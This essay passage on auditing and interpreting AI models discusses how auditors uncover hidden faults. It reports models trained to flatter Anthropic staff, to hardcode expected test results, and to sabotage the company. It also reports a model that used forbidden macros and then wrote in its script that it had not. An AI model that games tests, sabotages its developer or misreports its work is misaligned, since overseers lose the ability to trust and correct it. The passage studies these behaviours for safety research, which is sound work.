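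Some successful tests worked by revealing the frame. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the auditor discover this, but having the model write the user's side of a conversation did. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. The auditor then checked how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

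Internal tools sometimes produced the right clue without leading the auditor to the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Its sparse autoencoder features referred to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. The change intended to make models honest was worse because models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

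A more capable auditor might use the same clues better, so these results depend on both the tools and the auditor. The comparison also doesn't test examining how the model was made, because none of the tools let the auditor search the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning may make planted behaviours easier to find than faults that arise more diffusely.

In January 2026, Anthropic tested the methods it uses to check its models before release. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. Those three had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, so the result is reassuring only about open sabotage.

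### Explaining a single answer

Auditors look for lasting tendencies, but a model's internals might be more useful for explaining why it gave one particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report one such case. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

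The transcript fits several explanations, such as the model ignoring the tool, or checking its result and correcting it without saying so. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on its own answer. Another method, which traces how features influence one another, supported this by finding that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model processed the question. Someone without access to the internals could test the same explanation by using problems too hard for the model to solve unaided. If it then repeated the tool's wrong answers, that would suggest it had no answer of its own to use instead.

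Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether a model's internals help answer such questions in general. They collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from ordinary use of language models. In one, Google's Gemma model made a coding mistake, apparently because of two misleading parameter names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake. For each behaviour, an agent edited the prompt in several ways and reran the model to see how often the behaviour returned.

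Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better when, besides the transcript, it had a verbaliser, a sparse autoencoder or a model that answers questions about internal activity. This held for two models under study and three families of predictor.

The tools helped in some cases, including the coding mistake, but misled the predictor in others. Their output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

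Karvonen and colleagues point out that their test covers questions anyone can answer by running the model again. Companies more often use these tools where no such check exists, for example to ask whether a model knew that its code concealed something. Most of the behaviours they tested were also simple. They still conclude that claims about causes that rest on these tools alone should count only as suggestive evidence.

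They add that published case studies rarely report how much a reader could have learned from the transcript. An example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview shows why this matters. The model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, but a person who read the script would have suspected that too.

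### When developers withhold the frame

Premise 3 is that people can examine the choices around a model, but often only its developer can. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, lists secrecy as a source of opacity alongside complexity and the difficulty of understanding learned models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the training data nor the number of parameters. Simple systems can be kept secret too. Cofone and Strandburg describe how New York City assigns children to schools using priority rules and random numbers. Officials do not disclose the process to parents because, they say, parents might game it.

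Lazar argues that people who govern others, including through software, must be able to explain their decisions well enough for members of the community to tell whether the power is legitimate. Disclosing the frame would partly meet this requirement, but an outsider might still have to work out whether an effect came from GPT-4's training text, its fine-tuning, its rewards or the filters around the finished product.

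With many open models, outsiders can examine the internals but lack access to much of the frame, which is the opposite of the problem premise 3 assumes. For example, anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.3 70B, but Meta has not published its training text.

A model's internals can sometimes reveal part of a frame that its developer has withheld. In a 2025 experiment by Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, an agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. It inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A regulator could use this method to check a company's account of its fine-tuning if the company handed over both versions of the model. Confirming a suspicion may still require the training data. Anthropic could trace Claude's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training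 examples only because it could search the data.

### Which questions each approach can answer

Zednik gives the example of a system that estimates loan risk. An engineer who wants to improve it has to understand what happens between input and output, while an examiner has to check whether it complies with laws on privacy and discrimination. Such tasks require different evidence because they involve different questions.

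| Question | Frame | Behavioural tests | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did training reward? | Answers directly, if the developer discloses it | Give indirect clues, as when a model writes messages like those in its training data | Can give clues, especially after narrow fine-tuning |
| Was the target a good stand-in for the goal? | Can answer, together with facts about the world, such as who received intensive care | Can reveal harm, such as unequal errors between groups | Can draw attention to a bad target, but cannot say what people should want |
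| Which generalisation did the model learn? | Suggests candidates | Can separate candidates, if testers think of the right cases | Can suggest candidates nobody had considered, which then need testing |
| Why did one output occur? | Usually gives only general tendencies | Can show which parts of the prompt mattered, by changing them | Can show steps in between, if interventions confirm them |
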